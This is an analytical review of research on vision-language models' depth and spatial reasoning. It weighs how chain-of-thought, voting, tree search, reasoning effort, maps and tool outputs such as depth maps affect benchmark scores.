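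The serial explanation also fits relative depth poorly, since those questions involve only two objects. It is more plausible for long counts, path-following and large jigsaws. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025), which tests reasoning across separate parts of an image, raises the related possibility that models reach conclusions after assessing the image only briefly.

Models may also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Zhining Liu and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to everything except the regions that the models' deeper layers had identified as evidence. This improved accuracy in open models from four families without training, so failing to find the right place can't explain all the errors.

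### What outsiders can learn about closed models

All the probes and edits described here needed open models. For closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, the evidence comes from changing the input and comparing different outputs. When Dan gave the leading models a layout in place of the picture, their errors nearly vanished, so the difficulty lies in getting from the picture to the layout. That test can't show whether the encoder or the language model is responsible.

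Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, had models answer questions about indoor and street photos and separately write out the sizes, distances and directions of the objects. A program then worked out answers from each written layout. For closed models, the program's answers were often better than the models' direct answers, which suggests that the models did not use the layouts they could produce. In Dan's scenes, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5's maps gave the right answer for about 70% of statements, while its direct answers were 86% correct. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the maps left out the statements about height and Dan counted borderline results as wrong.

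Li and Yu also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash described layouts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.9 and 64.6 points) but answered questions much worse (47.7 and 58.9 points). They attribute this to Flash failing to use the layout it described. But they turned off Flash's reasoning and allowed Pro a small amount, so Pro's reasoning could account for the difference.

Results from small open models may not carry over to the leading closed ones. When Dan gave Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B the objects' exact floor positions and no picture, they got only 53.0% and 55.8% of the statements right. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 92% to 96% on the same input. The Qwen models therefore have trouble applying the relations as well as recovering the layout, so their errors may have causes the closed models don't share.

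## Whether reasoning in words helps

Reasoning in words before answering might help a model use visual information that it would otherwise leave unused. Written reasoning has raised scores in mathematics and logic so reliably that the leading developers now train models to reason without being asked. On perceptual tasks, it lowers many open models' scores by a few points and has almost no effect on others, but it can help when a question takes several steps to work out.

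### Three methods on one question

In the earlier kitchen photo, circle A is on the kettle and circle B is on the window frame. If the user asks only which point is nearer, the model replies with a letter. Researchers commonly use three methods to make it do more than that.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user adds a line such as "Let's think step by step". Asked which of two circles is closer, the model might write that circle A is on a kettle on the worktop and circle B is on the frame of a window behind the worktop, then answer A. Each word it writes depends on the image tokens, the question and everything written so far.

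Self-consistency means running the chain-of-thought prompt several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and taking the most common answer. If five runs end in A, A, B, A and B, the final answer is A. The runs may reason differently, for example by comparing apparent sizes or following the edge of the worktop, but only their final answers are counted.

Tree-of-thought replaces the single chain with a search. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) defines it as a method in which the model drafts several candidates for the next step, scores them, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. For the kitchen photo, the first step might be "compare the sizes of the two circled objects" or "find what each object rests on". The model should score the second higher, since a kettle and a window frame are not the same size in reality. It then drafts candidates for the following step and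 repeats the process until it reaches an answer.

Tree-of-thought was designed for text and originally tested on creative writing, small crosswords and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the method probably used more than 100 times the computation of a single chain of thought on the Game of 24. The model can check a branch in that game by doing the arithmetic, but in a depth question it can check a branch only against its own reading of the photo.

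### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model answers a two-option question five times, and each answer is independent and has probability p of being right. The majority is right with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities of getting three, four and five right answers. For p = 40%, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to about 32%.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
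|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

Voting favors a model's more common answer, even when that answer is wrong. This matters for depth, where models sometimes score below chance. Qwen3-VL-8B got 42.8% right in generated rooms where height in the frame was misleading. If it were that likely to be right on every question, a majority vote of five answers would lower its score to about 37%.

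Voting can also hurt a model whose average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, which have a misleading cue. Voting raises its accuracy to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, so its average falls from 60% to 58%.

Real samples aren't independent, either. Dan ran the same 600 CueClash statements three times, and GPT-5.5 gave the same answer from one run to the next on 89.5% of them. If it had the same chance of being right on every statement, equal to its overall accuracy of 78.5%, two runs would agree only 66% of the time. A vote across runs would therefore change few of GPT-5.5's answers, right or wrong.

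### Why words might not repair a misread image

The case against written reasoning on perceptual tasks goes like this:

1. The answer depends on a visual fact, such as whether the kettle is nearer than the window frame.
2. Writing adds no new information about the image, because the image tokens are already fixed when the model writes its first word.
3. The first steps of the chain state how the model reads the image, and the later steps build on those statements.
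4. If the reading is wrong, sound reasoning from it leads to a wrong answer, or to the right one only by luck.

*Chartography* (2026), a test of how well models read professional charts, explains the uneven benefits of extra reasoning by arguing that a longer chain of reasoning cannot reliably correct a misread image. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (2025) argues that words describe geometry poorly, since the model has to fit continuous distances and angles into a limited vocabulary. For example, "the kettle is near the front" does not specify how near.

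Premise 2 is true, but the model can use the same image tokens again at every word it writes. In the generated rooms where Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than chance, a probe could still read the correct depth order from its image tokens 99% of the time, so the model only needed to make better use of the information it had. The reply to the argument therefore disputes premise 3, on the grounds that a model can look at the image again while it reasons, notice that its first reading was wrong and correct it. This might recover a detail that the tokens still hold, but not one that the encoder never kept.

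*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split models' chains of thought into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark passages that questioned either the reasoning ("my earlier assumption might be wrong") or the reading of the image ("let me double-check the image"). Doubts about the reasoning peaked around the middle of the chain, while doubts about the image became steadily rarer. Hiding key parts of the images behind mosaics increased both kinds of doubt, but the models still seldom declined to answer.

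These counts are an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the image. A model can use the image tokens without writing that it is doing so, or write that it will check the image and then not check it.

*See2Think* (2026) tests having models work with new images during their reasoning. For flat diagrams, reasoning directly from the original image did best. In three-dimensional scenes, having the model plan visual actions did slightly better. In real-world settings, no strategy had a clear advantage.

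### VSI-Bench

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, tested all three prompting methods on VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, labs and factories. The questions ask, for example, how many cabinets a room has, how tall a stool is or how far the keyboard is from the television. People averaged 79% on a 400-question subset, 33 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of 15 models. Yang and colleagues then compared Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers under each method with its ordinary answers.

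| Method | What the researchers did | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Added "Let's think step by step" | About −4% |
| Self-consistency | Took the majority of five chains of thought | −1.1% |
| Tree-of-thought | Had the model draft plans and choose one, then write three answers and choose the one it was most confident in | About −4% |

The five votes recovered most of what a single chain had lost, but they still didn't beat an answer without any reasoning.

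The effect varied widely between tasks. Scores rose for order of appearance and absolute distance, but fell by 8% to 21% for the size of rooms and objects. The size questions ask for a number, and the score is the share of ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that the estimate meets. A model that guesses 39 centimetres for a 50-centimetre stool is off by 22%, so it meets six of the ten and scores 60%. Knowing how tall stools usually are is therefore enough for a decent score, and a long chain of reasoning may have moved Gemini away from a sensible first guess. Because the largest losses were on questions that depend partly on general knowledge, the 4% is a poor estimate of the effect on depth or position.

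As a check, Yang and colleagues ran chain-of-thought on 500 questions from VideoMME, a general test of video understanding. Their table shows accuracy rising from 77.2% to 79.8%, but their text gives the gain as 1.6%. They conclude that these methods help with general visual tasks but harm spatial reasoning. That is a broad conclusion from one 2024 model and one version of each method.

Few studies have tested tree-of-thought on perceptual tasks, and this one still appears to be the main evidence. It used a shallow version of the method, modelled on the creative-writing set-up, with one choice among plans and one among answers, so it provides little evidence about a deep search that scores every step. A deeper search would still have the same weakness, because the model that misread the scene would also score the branches.

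### Drawing a map first

Yang and colleagues had more success with a different intermediate step. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to place the centre of each object on a 10 by 10 grid, as on a floor plan, and then answer using the grid.

| Input for the relative distance questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video only | 46% |
| Video, after drawing a 20 × 20 map | 54% |
| Video, after drawing a 10 × 10 map | 56% |
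| Video and the true 10 × 10 map | 66% |
| Video and the true 20 × 20 map | 78% |

The gain from 46% to 56% is less certain than it looks. All the scores are even percentages, which suggests a test of 50 questions, the number per task in the 400-question subset. If so, the map raised the total from 23 right answers to 28. Even if it changed only five answers, all for the better, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16. If it also turned some right answers wrong, chance would be an even likelier explanation. The larger gains with the true maps are harder to attribute to chance.

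Gemini's own maps got the distance between neighbouring objects right to within one grid square 64% of the time, but accuracy fell sharply for objects farther apart. This may be why its own map helped less than the true one.

The map is also a form of reasoning in text, since the model writes it as a list of positions. If the gain is real, the type of intermediate step matters. Listing positions requires the model to commit to a layout, which a prompt to think step by step does not.

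### Seventeen models on thirteen benchmarks

Kancheti and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of 17 models on 13 benchmarks of spatial questions, including BLINK and CV-Bench. They tested each model with a plain prompt and with one that told it to write out its thinking before answering. They then added four more OpenAI models. The table shows average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks for some of the models.

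| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68% | 59.68% | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11% | 64.50% | −2.61 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39% | 61.91% | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35% | 62.26% | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.07% | 65.43% | −0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.55% | +0.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78% | 69.86% | +0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65% | 69.00% | −0.65 |
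| GPT-5-nano | 61.86% | 60.63% | −1.23 |

Kancheti and colleagues write that chain-of-thought "consistently degrades" performance in visual spatial reasoning, and they put the average loss for open models at about 3%. Their description fits the direction of the effect in open models. Across seven ordinary open models and 13 benchmarks, scores fell in 69 of 91 comparisons, rose in 21 and stayed the same in one. All seven models also scored lower on average with chain-of-thought.

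The losses are modest, though, and some look like formatting failures. Based on the figures in the paper's appendix, the seven models lost 2.5 points on average. InternVL3.5-38B lost the most, and more than half of its loss came from two benchmarks. On one, MMSI-Bench, its score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%. That is about half what guessing would get, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer.

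Reasoning did not have a consistent effect on the OpenAI models. Three of the five gained a little and two lost a little, and no change was larger than 1.23 points. GPT-5 may also reason before it answers even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, so its result with the plain prompt is a doubtful baseline.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. On BLINK, all seven models that scored clearly above chance did worse with reasoning, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. These included GPT-4o, although its average over the 13 benchmarks rose. On 3DSRBench, which asks about the locations and orientations of objects in three dimensions, six of the same seven models did better with reasoning, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Many BLINK questions depend on a single judgement about the image, such as which circle is nearer, whereas questions about orientation require more inference. This could explain the different results,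 but the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

Kancheti and colleagues also tested eight models that other teams had built by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason. When reasoning as intended, seven scored lower than the original model did with a plain prompt, and the eighth, Vision-G1, scored 0.6 points higher. Six of the eight scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher when told to answer directly than when reasoning. GThinker scored 23 points lower when told to answer directly because it often wrote blank lines until it reached its output limit, a failure unrelated to vision.

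### Reasoning about a grey image

The same study looked for a cause by replacing every image with a plain grey one. With the usual answer options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 38.59% across the 13 benchmarks, about the same as the 38.83% expected from guessing. Five of the eight models trained to reason scored between 41% and 43.2%, GThinker scored 44.17% and Vision-G1 scored 44.46%, so these seven seem to have found some clues in the questions alone. The eighth, R1-Onevision, scored only 28.10%, probably because it often failed to name an option. Vision-G1 was the only reasoning model to beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on real images, but it also scored highest on the grey ones, so part of its lead may come from better guesses.

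Kancheti and colleagues then added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now the right answer to every question.

| Model | Chose "cannot determine" |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain prompt | 76.41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | 43.40% |
| VL-Rethinker | 47.73% |
| Vision-G1 | 25.28% |
| Vision-R1 | 7.29% |
| GThinker | 5.55% |

Asking the same model to reason first cut its rate of correct refusals on blank images from 76% to 43%. This is the best evidence in the study that chain-of-thought reasoning can lead a model to invent visual facts, because only the prompt changed.

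These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. On OmniSpatial, one of the 13 benchmarks, the prompt told models to pick the most plausible option when uncertain and never to refuse, so a model that chose "cannot determine" would have disobeyed it. The reasoning models may also have learned in training to always give an answer, since practice questions normally have one. And the tests with blank images don't show how often models make things up about real photos.

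The researchers suggest that short chains of reasoning do less harm. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per question, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600 and used more phrases like "wait" and "let me reconsider". The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning, so GPT-5-mini's short written chain may follow a long hidden one.

### Long chains

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested how the length of reasoning affects accuracy. They interrupted three open models trained to reason at commas, full stops and line breaks, and made them answer at once. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, a drop that cancelled nearly all of the gain from reasoning.

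GPT-5 then sorted the wrong answers of one of the models, Vision-R1. Misread images accounted for 55% and faulty logic for 33%. In 32% of the cases with a misread image, the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped earlier.

That last figure is biased toward the idea that long reasoning spoils a good initial reading of the image, because it counts a case as recoverable if the model was right at any earlier point in the chain. A model that guessed independently among four options at each of four stopping points would be right at least once 68% of the time. The figure also leaves out cases in which an early answer was wrong and further reasoning corrected it. The rise and fall in accuracy is better evidence because it includes changes in both directions.

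Tian and colleagues blame "visual forgetting". As the chain of reasoning grew, the share of the model's attention that went to the image tokens shrank to almost nothing. Some of this is unavoidable, since the number of image tokens is fixed while the text keeps growing. To test their explanation, they showed the model the image again at four points along the chain. Attention to the image jumped each time, and final accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" helped less. The result supports the reply that a model can look again, and it suggests that models do too little of this unprompted. But the gain is small next to the share of errors that come from misreading, so a second look leaves most misreadings uncorrected.

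### Where reasoning raises scores

The effect of reasoning in words depends on the kind of question. Jin and colleagues compared direct answers with chain-of-thought in 14 models on 12 types of task. Reasoning lowered scores by 4.6% for locating things in an image and by 4.8% for counting. It raised them by 6.1% in mathematics, 2.9% in science and 4.9% on questions about several images. On the questions about several images, models tended to describe each image and then compare the descriptions, which works when a description can include the details needed to answer.

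Other tests from 2026 gave similar results. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about video as it plays, compared nine pairs of models with and without thinking. Thinking lowered scores by an average of 1.0 point on questions about the current view and raised them by 3.9 points on questions that require combining evidence from several frames. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), chain-of-thought added 1.1% overall but had little effect or hurt performance on spotting differences, three-dimensional questions and counting patterns. On GeoMeter, the best models improved only slightly when Azad and colleagues spelled out the steps for them.

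Asking a model to review its own reasoning also has mixed results. *SpatiaLab* (2026) added such a review to chain-of-thought for InternVL3-78B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores improved on depth, size and orientation but fell on relative position and navigation.

The largest reported gain from chain-of-thought comes from a test of what people in a scene can see. In *Seeing Through Their Eyes*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2024) photographed LEGO scenes and a person facing walls of dots, and wrote 230 two-option questions, such as whether the brown-haired figure can see the cat. Twelve models averaged 83% on control questions, such as whether there is a cat in the picture, but just over 54% on questions that depended on someone's viewpoint. Chain-of-thought raised the viewpoint scores by 13% on average but did not help with the control questions.

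This pattern makes sense if reasoning helps a model combine facts it can already see. To decide whether a figure sees the cat, a viewer can find the figure, work out which way it faces, and check for obstacles between it and the cat. Finding the cat takes one look, so there are no facts to combine.

The gain was uneven, though. Gemini and the open models improved by more than 20%, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku didn't improve, and Claude 3 Opus got worse. Góral and colleagues call the improvement slight and inconsistent between the two sets of photos. Some models also kept choosing the same letter when the options swapped places. Such a model scores 50% because the test averages over both orders, so reasoning may have produced some of the gain by breaking this habit rather than by improving judgement of viewpoints.

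### Chain-of-thought on CueClash

Dan also tested chain-of-thought on CueClash, telling models to reason step by step about the three-dimensional geometry. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, gained more than any other, rising from 56% to 70%. But its shortcut gap tripled from 9 to 27 points. Because the picture-plane cue is right for exactly half of the statements, the overall accuracy and the gap together give the accuracy on each half:

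| Model | Cue right, one-word answer | Cue right, reasoning | Cue wrong, one-word answer | Cue wrong, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 84% | 52% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% | 71% | 44% | 46% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 76% | 83% | 49% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82% | 81% | 58% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 95% | 61% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 95% | 75% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 93% | 69% | 68% |

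Most of Llama's improvement is on statements where the flat picture gives the right answer. Reasoning seems to have helped it follow the picture more carefully, but helped only slightly when the picture is misleading. Gemma shows the same pattern. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro improved about equally on both kinds of statement, so reasoning doesn't always help more when the flat picture is right.

These gains call for some caution because Llama, Gemma and Nova also did badly when Dan gave them the exact floor positions. Their trouble goes beyond vision, so Dan doesn't interpret their gaps. The instruction to reason changed almost nothing for GPT-5.5, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, possibly because they already reason a little at the low effort setting.

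### More reasoning effort

Raising the reasoning effort helped more than the prompt did. When allowed up to 16,384 thinking tokens, the three leading models improved most on the misleading "fits" statements, in which an object looks too wide for a gap but fits through it, or looks narrow enough but doesn't fit.

| Model | Misleading "fits", low effort | Misleading "fits", high effort | All statements, low effort | All statements, high effort |
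|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 57% | 78.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 88% | 85.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50% | 68% | 81.7% | 83.0% |

GPT-5.5 went from 20 right answers to 34 on the 60 misleading "fits" statements. This is the best counterexample to the claim that reasoning in words can't correct a model's first reading of an image, because the images were the same and the score rose from well below chance to above it. The gain is also consistent with the idea that reasoning helps when there is something to work out, since a viewer has to judge two widths and allow for the distance of each. Even so, GPT-5.5 still got 43% of these statements wrong, and with a smaller budget of 4,096 tokens Gemini scored 80.3% overall, slightly worse than at low effort.

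Results on other tests are mostly positive for the strongest models but vary widely. In *Chartography*, 11 of 12 models scored higher on charts at a higher reasoning setting, with a median gain of 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 gained 15.5 points and Grok 4.5 lost 0.6. These gains seem to conflict with the view that deliberation can't correct a wrong reading, unless the models were reading the charts correctly and failing at later steps.

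*CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images with six-step questions. On 200 questions, high reasoning effort raised the score of one of OpenAI's Sol models from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. According to the paper, more effort draws attention to more details of the image but doesn't ensure that the model interprets them correctly. The Sol model's score rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress patterns in a loaded material. Each type had only ten cases, so the drop amounts to two answers.

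Guo and colleagues found that more reasoning effort generally improved scores on the Humanity's Sixth Sense test, but models often did best on individual skills at intermediate settings. GPT-6 Astra's score for working out what had happened earlier in a scene fell 14 points when its effort was raised from high to the next setting. If the test's 522 questions are spread evenly over its eleven skills, that is about seven fewer correct answers, which could be partly luck.

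The type of input can matter more than the amount of thinking. *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) tests models on knots shown either as drawings or as a text code that lists the crossings. Thinking raised GPT-5's overall score from 43.00% to 52.25%. On tasks with the text code, its score rose 25 points in one case and 47 in another, but most scores on tasks with drawings changed by less than 10 points or fell. Thinking did help GPT-5 judge whether two drawn knots had the same code, raising its score from 63% to 75%.

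Extra reasoning effort has helped least on tasks designed to need repeated looking. On ActiveVision, Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its extra-high setting, which increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold but produced only seven more right answers out of 85. Claude Fable 5 became no more accurate when they spent 31 times as much per question. *MentisOculi* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles of increasing difficulty. Apart from Gemini 3, the models couldn't reliably beat chance even at the easiest level on any task except fitting pieces into a form board, so too short a chain of thought doesn't explain their failures.

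Giving models more visual input has a clearer effect than having them reason in words. Guo and colleagues tested four models on 234 questions about videos, varying the number of frames from 10 to 500. All four did worst with 10 frames, and GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher with 500 frames than with 10. Ten frames can miss the moment needed to answer a question, which reasoning cannot supply.

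## Giving the model maps, measurements, tools or training

Longer reasoning leaves a model with the image tokens it already had. Other remedies give it something new to work with. On the kitchen photo, where the question is whether the kettle or the window frame is nearer, they would work like this:

- A program draws on the photo before the model receives it, for example by enlarging the circles or putting a numbered, coloured mask over each object.
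- A specialist vision model such as Depth Anything estimates the depth at every pixel. The vision-language model receives the result as a picture, called a depth map, or as numbers.
- The vision-language model writes code while it reasons. The code might enlarge the area around the kettle or run Depth Anything, and the model looks at the result before deciding what to do next.
- Developers train the model further on thousands of depth questions with known answers.

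Each remedy can raise a score without making the model any better at judging depth. If a depth map already shows which object is nearer, the model only has to compare two values. One way to check whether the tool explains the gain is to test how well a simple program does with the same tool output. On BLINK's depth questions, comparing Depth Anything's estimates at the two points gives the right answer almost every time, so a model that scores 84% with the same depth map is not using all the information in it.

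### Labels on the image

The size and colour of BLINK's circles affected GPT-4V's results, and heavier overlays have larger effects. In *Visual Sketchpad*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested Set-of-Mark, which covers each object or region with a coloured, numbered mask. They also built the system the paper is named after, which lets a model call visual tools. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on two BLINK tasks.

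| Input | Relative depth | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Labelled photo only | 62.9% | 83.2% |
| Photo and labelled photo | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Photo and Visual Sketchpad | 83.9% | 81.1% |

The masks helped with spatial relations, probably because they show where each object begins and ends. They lowered GPT-4o's depth score by 9 points, possibly because they hid shading, texture and the circles. When GPT-4o saw the plain photo alongside the masks, it got four more of the 124 depth questions right than with the photo alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

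### Visual Sketchpad

In Visual Sketchpad, the model writes a plan, then a short Python program that calls a tool, and receives the resulting picture. It repeats these steps until it is ready to answer. The tools include the depth estimator Depth Anything, an object detector that draws boxes, a segmentation model that draws masks, and functions for cropping, enlarging and overlaying images. The system needs no training.

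| BLINK task | GPT-4 Turbo | With Sketchpad | GPT-4o | With Sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 66.1% | 68.5% | 71.8% | 83.9% |
| Spatial relation | 68.5% | 80.4% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| Jigsaw | 64.7% | 68.5% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Visual correspondence | 48.8% | 52.3% | 73.3% | 80.8% |
| Semantic correspondence | 30.9% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 58.3% |

For depth, both models relied on Depth Anything, which gets only 3 of the 124 questions wrong on its own. GPT-4o still got 20 wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo hardly improved, so models can misread even an accurate depth map.

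Sketchpad had no tool for matching points between photos, so the gains on the two correspondence tasks must have another explanation. Enlarging or segmenting the images may have helped the models see better. The prompt may also have helped, since Kim and colleagues note that it includes worked examples of BLINK tasks.

Later models seem to gain less. When Kim and colleagues ran Sketchpad with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's average over the same five tasks rose from 76.5% to 78.3%, and it used 13 times as many tokens. On simple drawings of lines, circles and letters, Sketchpad lowered the average from 65.6% to 47.4%. The score for counting line crossings fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, the same as guessing.

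Drawing works best when the question is in words. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick) had GPT-4o write drawing code and then look at the resulting picture. On pictures made of typed characters, which the model receives as text, its accuracy at recognising words rose from 27.2% with chain-of-thought to 66.4%, and at recognising Japanese characters from 1.1% to 73.8%. All the information was already in the text, and the drawing put it into a form that the model could see. But a model that redraws a photo can only draw what it managed to see in it.

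### Searching for a helpful edit

Kim and colleagues automated the search for useful image overlays and edits. An AI agent proposes a change to the image, writes the code, tries it on 30 example questions and studies the mistakes before proposing another. After 50 rounds, the system applies the best edit, unchanged, to all the remaining questions. The search uses about as many tokens as answering 273 questions with Sketchpad, but each answer afterwards uses only slightly more than answering without an edit.

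| BLINK task | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Sketchpad | With the best edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 120 | 75.8% | 70.8% | 95.8% |
| Relative depth | 94 | 83.0% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Spatial relation | 113 | 81.4% | 85.8% | 86.7% |
| Semantic correspondence | 109 | 55.0% | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| Visual correspondence | 142 | 87.3% | 90.9% | 89.4% |

Only the jigsaw result is a large improvement. The best edit for depth produced two more correct answers out of 94, even though the agent could use Depth Anything.

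For the jigsaw, the agent used a depth estimator, a tool that wasn't designed for matching pieces. Its code places each candidate piece in the gap and runs the estimator on the completed pictures. The wrong piece tends to leave a visible break in the depth map, which makes the difference between the pieces much easier to see, though the model still has to choose one. Kim and colleagues also report that the method kept most of its gains when the agent had only basic drawing and cropping functions, which suggests that some edits help a model use its own vision.

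They conclude that the edits rarely carry over from one model to another. Their table for the line-crossing task is more mixed than that:

| Edit | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 66.3% | 8.2% |
| Found with Gemini: show worked examples of crossings | 90.5% | 82.9% | 59.1% |
| Found with Claude: cut the image into overlapping pieces and count in each | 87.9% | 87.8% | 31.0% |
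| Found with GPT-4o: crop the important regions | 62.3% | 35.0% | 57.1% |

Two of the three edits helped every model, and GPT-4o did slightly better with Gemini's edit than with its own. The third edit, cropping, didn't transfer and nearly halved Claude's score.

### Tool output as text

Janjua and colleagues argue that models benefit little from tools because the tools' output is a picture. Their method, Perception Programs, turns that output into short structured text that gives each location as coordinates from 0 to 1,000. The method needs no training.

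| Task | Tool | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Depth Anything | The lowest and highest depth value in each cell of a grid, and which neighbouring cells are in front of others |
| Camera motion | RAFT, which estimates how each pixel moves between two frames | "Left" or "right" for each cell of a grid |
| Visual correspondence | LoFTR | Pairs of coordinates for matching points in the two photos |
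| Jigsaw | Standard measures of image similarity | A score from 0 to 1 for how well the top and left edges of each piece fit |
| Object localization | LLMDet, an object detector | The name, box and confidence for each object found |
| Semantic correspondence | DIFT | A similarity score for each of the four options |

Janjua and colleagues tested depth with HardBLINK, a harder test that Bigverdi, Luo and colleagues made from BLINK's depth photos in *Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2024). Each photo has three, four or five marked points instead of two, and the model has to name the nearest without being given options. All the points are at mid-height, so the model can't use the rule that lower points are nearer. Guessing would get about 26% on average.

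Janjua and colleagues compared each model on its own, with the tool's output as a picture, and with the text version.

| Task | GPT-5 Mini | With picture | With text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With picture | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (HardBLINK) | 52.42% | 65.05% | 81.45% | 57.79% | 61.83% | 77.68% |
| Camera motion | 41.35% | 45.11% | 86.47% | 48.12% | 33.83% | 63.91% |
| Visual correspondence | 76.74% | 75.58% | 94.19% | 91.86% | 91.86% | 96.51% |
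| Jigsaw | 76.00% | 66.00% | 91.33% | 78.00% | 88.00% | 96.67% |
| Object localization | 58.20% | 59.02% | 93.44% | 70.49% | 57.38% | 77.05% |
| Semantic correspondence | 53.24% | 53.24% | 64.03% | 64.03% | 66.19% | 74.10% |
| Average | 59.7% | 60.7% | 85.2% | 68.4% | 66.5% | 81.0% |

The pictures made almost no difference on average, while the text added 25 points for GPT-5 Mini and 13 for Gemini. The format of the tool's output may not explain the whole gain, because the text also includes the coordinates of the marked points, so the model doesn't have to find the circles.

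These gains mostly show that the tools had solved the tasks. The model only has to pick the piece with the higher scores on the jigsaw, and the highest of four numbers on semantic correspondence. Always picking DIFT's highest number, without a vision-language model, had scored 71.22%, which is more than GPT-5 Mini got with the text and only four questions fewer than Gemini.

On HardBLINK, the tool almost always agrees with the answer key, because Bigverdi and colleagues also used Depth Anything to place the points. A program that reads the correct values from a heavily compressed version of the tool's depth maps still gets 94% to 97% right. GPT-5 Mini's 81.45% therefore measures how well it can look up coordinates in a table of depths.

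Judging camera motion takes little perception once the model has the text. The small Qwen3-VL-4B scored 93.98% with the text, 30 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Janjua and colleagues gave the small models a worked example of how to infer the camera's direction from the direction of pixel movement, but gave Gemini none. Gemini probably had trouble with the convention, since the scene shifts right in the picture when the camera moves left.

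Janjua and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 Mini can read a depth map itself. They showed it five examples of depth maps turned into text and had it fill in the depth values for a new one. They measured how well its ordering of the grid cells from near to far matched the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The match was reasonable for a three-by-three grid but fell quickly towards 0 as the grid became finer. On HardBLINK with five points, GPT-5 Mini scored about 50% with its own reading of the map, whatever the grid size. When given the correct text instead, it scored higher as the grid became finer.

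With GPT-5 Mini and five points per photo, Visual Sketchpad also scored higher with text (79.84%) than with pictures (56.45%). In this set-up, GPT-5 Mini wrote code to process the numbers, so it had even less to perceive.

### True maps

Exact floor positions nearly eliminated the three leading models' errors on Dan's CueClash, but a correct map doesn't help every model. *ViSRA* (Mou, He and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a correct map of each room along with the video for 779 questions from VSI-Bench. The model's scores fell on six of the eight question types, including judging the direction of one object from another, which a person could read directly from the map.

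Mou and colleagues conclude that existing models lack a human-like grasp of space, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one model with 7 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 20 to 32 points on VSI-Bench's relative distance questions when given true maps. Dan's small Qwen3-VL models did badly even with exact positions, as did Mou and colleagues' model. A map seems to help only a model that can already work with positions.

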